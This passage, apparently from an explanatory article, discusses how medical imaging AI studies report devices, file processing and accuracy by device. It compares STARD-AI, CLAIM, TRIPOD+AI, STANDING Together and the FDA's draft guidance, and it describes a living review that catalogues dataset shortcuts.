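| Later conversions | Resized, saved as PNG | Resized, saved as PNG | |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.864 |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 0% | 52% |
| Specificity | 65% | 100% | 93% |

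The earlier columns show that the model never flags anyone photographed with camera B. A reader who saw only the last column might think the model just had a high threshold for flagging patients. A paper should give patient counts separately for the training, tuning and test sets, and confidence intervals for the accuracy figures. It should also break down dates separately if they differ by diagnosis as well as by camera.

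Several guidelines request parts of this table. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy that use AI. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe how more than 240 people took part in agreeing it, and how it adds or changes 18 items compared with the 2015 version for diagnostic tests in general. The wording of the items appears in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. The table sets them beside the requests in the FDA's draft:

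| Detail | STARD-AI | FDA draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Manufacturer and model | Acquisition devices and conditions, compatible input devices |
| Places and dates | Where and when the study found its participants | Names of the sites and the period of collection |
| Processing | Acquisition protocol and preprocessing, in enough detail to replicate | Data cleaning, preprocessing and augmentation |
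| File format and compression | Not named, though preprocessing could include them | Not named in the requests about data, though preprocessing could include them |
| Devices divided by diagnosis | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| Accuracy by device | Any analyses of variability in accuracy | Subgroup results by site and by equipment, such as camera brand |

Under STARD-AI, studies should also report the technical characteristics of the training, validation and test sets, and how any external dataset differs from them. The item on bias covers assessments "if undertaken", so a team can comply without ever looking for a shortcut. That item is blank in one preprint's completed copy of the checklist.

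CLAIM is a checklist for AI in medical imaging. Its 2024 update added an item on the image acquisition protocol, according to Tejani and Klontzas (2024) in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. The update also discourages the word "validation" in favour of "internal testing" and "external testing", which should make it easier to see whether a test included new devices. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for prediction models of every kind, calls for a description of preprocessing and of any differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals. It isn't written for images, so an author could follow it without mentioning a camera.

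The STANDING Together recommendations concentrate on a different source of bias, which is which patients a dataset represents and how. According to AuntMinnie, more than 350 experts in 58 countries contributed to them. Under them, dataset makers should record relevant patient attributes, explain any gaps, and publish totals instead of individual records if the details might identify someone. Publishing totals would also work for devices, since a hospital that won't release the scanner and date for each patient can still publish a count of scanners by diagnosis and year.

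The FDA's draft goes further than the checklists on testing. The agency recommends test data from sites that took no part in development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks manufacturers to test the device against foreseeable changes in its input. Those who submit a monitoring plan may include checks for input shifts after the product is on sale. A new camera or a changed export setting would be such a shift. MedTech Dive reports that Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, said developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients. Such data can still contain a link between device and disease, as they will if a hospital sends its sickest patients to the portable machine.

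The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026. MedTech Dive listed it among the documents the FDA might finalise in fiscal 2026 if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has now made finalising it one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. No final version seems to have appeared since.

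### How often the details are available

There seems to be no good count of how many papers or public datasets report which devices were used for each diagnosis. The available evidence is mostly about how often they report patients' characteristics, which authors have been encouraged more to report. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues write that public datasets typically lack demographic information, and that none of the four fetal ultrasound datasets they name provides any. They cite a review of US brain MRI studies from 2010 to 2020 in which 77% reported the participants' sex, 10% their race and 4% their ethnicity. Device details may well be reported more often than that in MRI, where the scanner is part of the method, and less often in clinical photography. For example, the main text of the retinal autism study didn't name a camera.

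*Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (2025) attributes frequent mistakes and gaps in DICOM files to manual data entry. Fields filled in automatically, such as the manufacturer, should be more reliable than typed descriptions, but converting the files later can still delete them.

Information about a dataset's flaws may also exist without reaching its users. CheXpert, one of the largest public collections of chest radiographs, came out without a datasheet, the standard document that describes how a dataset was made. Some of its makers later helped to write one, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that the original dataset's page did not link to it.

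Their living review is meant to close this gap. It combines a regularly updated paper, a separate document with a permanent identifier for each dataset, and a searchable database that links datasets to later findings about them. The first version covered 16 datasets of skin lesions and chest radiographs and 24 later contributions, such as new annotations and evidence of shortcuts. The review classifies shortcuts by origin. Some come from the patient, such as age and body build. Others come from the surroundings, either as visible objects, such as a ruler or a chest drain, or as effects of the imaging process, which may be invisible. A dermatology researcher could use these categories to find a relevant warning from ophthalmology.

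The review relies on volunteers to add findings and has no system yet for checking them. A dataset with no recorded shortcut may be one nobody has examined, so a developer still has to count the devices and inspect the files.
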